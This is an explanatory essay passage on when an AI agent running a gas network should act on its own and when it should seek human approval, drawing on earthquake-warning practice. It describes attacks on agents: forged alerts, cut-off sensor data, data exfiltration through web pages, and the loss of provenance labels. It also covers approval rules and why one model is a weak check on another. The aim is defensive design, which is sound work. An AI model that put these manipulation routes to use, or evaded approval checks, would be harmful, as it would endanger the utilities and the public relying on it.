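Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can study the agent's rules and look for a way around them. An attacker who wanted the gas to stay on during a disaster could forge a cancellation or cut off the seismometers' readings. Cutting off the readings would stop the agent from acting if it ignored all missing data. But if it closed the valves whenever data went missing, an attacker could use the same method to shut off the city's gas. The safer response to missing data is to send a crew and let the valves' local controllers work independently.

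Attackers can also choose errors that a model is likely to accept. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models more readily adopt a wrong answer that they already rated as likely. Tests with random wrong values can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

Waghmare and Sufi examined a safeguard against manipulation under which an agent that has read data needs approval to send anything to an unapproved destination. In recorded tests, it would have stopped all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, while a rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped 18. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. Its advantage over the simpler rule came entirely from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data, so the result may not hold for other attacks.

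Seismologists can use long catalogues of past earthquakes to estimate how often strong ones occur. An agent that reads supplier messages or news may have no such record. Its developer can still calculate how common an event must be for an action to be worthwhile. Suppose an alarm detects 95 per cent of real events and goes off falsely on one in 1,000 occasions without an event. An action with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 is then worthwhile if at least about one occasion in 8,500 is a real event. The developer may be able to judge whether the true rate is far above or below that without knowing it exactly.

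A warning centre chooses among a handful of messages, but an agent may have hundreds of tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might see the change a tool made, which depends on where a company uses the tool.

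Different models are also less independent than instruments that measure different things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

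Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the figures may have changed. Still, reading a seismometer is a much better check on the gas agent's decision than asking another model to approve it.

### What an agent can do that a fixed rule cannot

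An agent can look for evidence that nobody thought to include in a rule. After the Nevada alert, it could check for customer reports of gas leaks, check readings from a university's seismometers, or read a notice about a communications fault. In a real earthquake, it could learn that a bridge had collapsed and send crews another way.

Some models use this kind of context well. When Merimi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 exactly the news related to each decision, it chose correctly 99 per cent of the time. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, chose correctly 59 per cent of the time. The test used invented events and clear notices, so real feeds would probably be harder.

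More searching does not always help, because an agent may find only copies of the original alert. Searching also takes time, so in the gas network a simple controller should close a valve when the ground shakes, while the agent handles decisions that can wait a minute or more, such as where to send crews and what to tell customers.

Provenance is harder to preserve when an agent can read any source. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels on untrusted data can disappear when a model paraphrases or combines its sources. Distrusting everything the model derives from such data would be safer but would block much of its useful work. A compromise is to let the agent use any source to decide what to investigate but accept only identified, independent sources as grounds for closing a valve.

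### The case for requiring approval

Human approval makes the most sense when a mistake would be permanent, the evidence is unfamiliar and a delay would do little harm. *Parallax* (2026), a design for safer agents, saves the state of its own system before a destructive action there, but calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside that system, because restoring a saved state cannot undo them.

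A person may also have evidence that the agent lacks. A gas engineer can call a colleague across the city and ask whether the ground shook. If a hundred utilities ran the same model, one misleading message could lead them all to make the same mistake at once. A hundred engineers would be less likely to do so, because each has local knowledge.

Evidence from missile warning and laboratory tests suggests that people often defer to a reliable machine, so an approval button alone offers little protection. The reviewer should see the direct sensor readings as well as the agent's conclusion. It is also useful to work out how to reverse an action and show the steps before anyone approves it, as *POLAR* (2026) does.

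Too many requests would wear reviewers down. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded tests, the rules would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a way to limit requests. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *r*/*w*, where *r* is the cost of referring the decision and *w* the cost of a mistake. If a referral takes $50 of staff time and a mistake costs $5,000, that chance must be above 99 per cent. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right would refer too few decisions.

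An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it, as *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out. Each approval should expire, and the agent should recheck the conditions right before acting.

### The case for acting automatically

Automatic action is most useful where harm grows while people decide. Before Tokyo's gas company installed its present system, staff had to travel to the valves, and shutting off the supply took 40 hours. Operators can now do it remotely in ten minutes, using readings from about 4,000 local seismometers. Gas can leak into a damaged house during those ten minutes, so household meters also shut off automatically. JST reports that they did so in areas of strong shaking in the great earthquake of 2011, protecting about three million households. The company itself suspended supplies to only about 30,000 homes, according to Inomata, Norito and colleagues (2013).

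The gas example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a closure, the delay adds 10 per cent of the fire damage in a district, and the engineer catches 80 per cent of mistaken closures. Approval then costs $300,000 for each necessary closure and saves an average of $240,000 for each mistaken one, so it is worthwhile only if more than 56 per cent of proposed closures are mistakes. The share should be far lower when two seismometers both record very strong shaking.

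Automatic closure still has drawbacks. The California Seismic Safety Commission notes that standards deliberately make earthquake-activated gas valves close at fairly low levels of shaking, because nobody can predict exactly which buildings will be damaged. If thousands close needlessly, residents may wait days for a technician, and some may restore the gas themselves without checking for leaks. The report's task committee did not recommend requiring such devices statewide.

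An operator can act on weaker evidence when the action is easy to reverse. Grants Pass, Oregon, uses ShakeAlert messages to close valves at its water reservoirs, according to WaterISAC's *The Benefits of USGS's Earthquake Early Warning System for Critical Infrastructure*. After a false alert, an operator can reopen the valves without visiting every customer.

The gas agent should therefore have more authority to close valves than to reopen them. Local controllers can close a valve without approval when the ground shakes violently, because a delay could let a fire start. Reopening should wait for a qualified person in each building, even if the agent is certain that the alert was false, because the pilot lights may have gone out.
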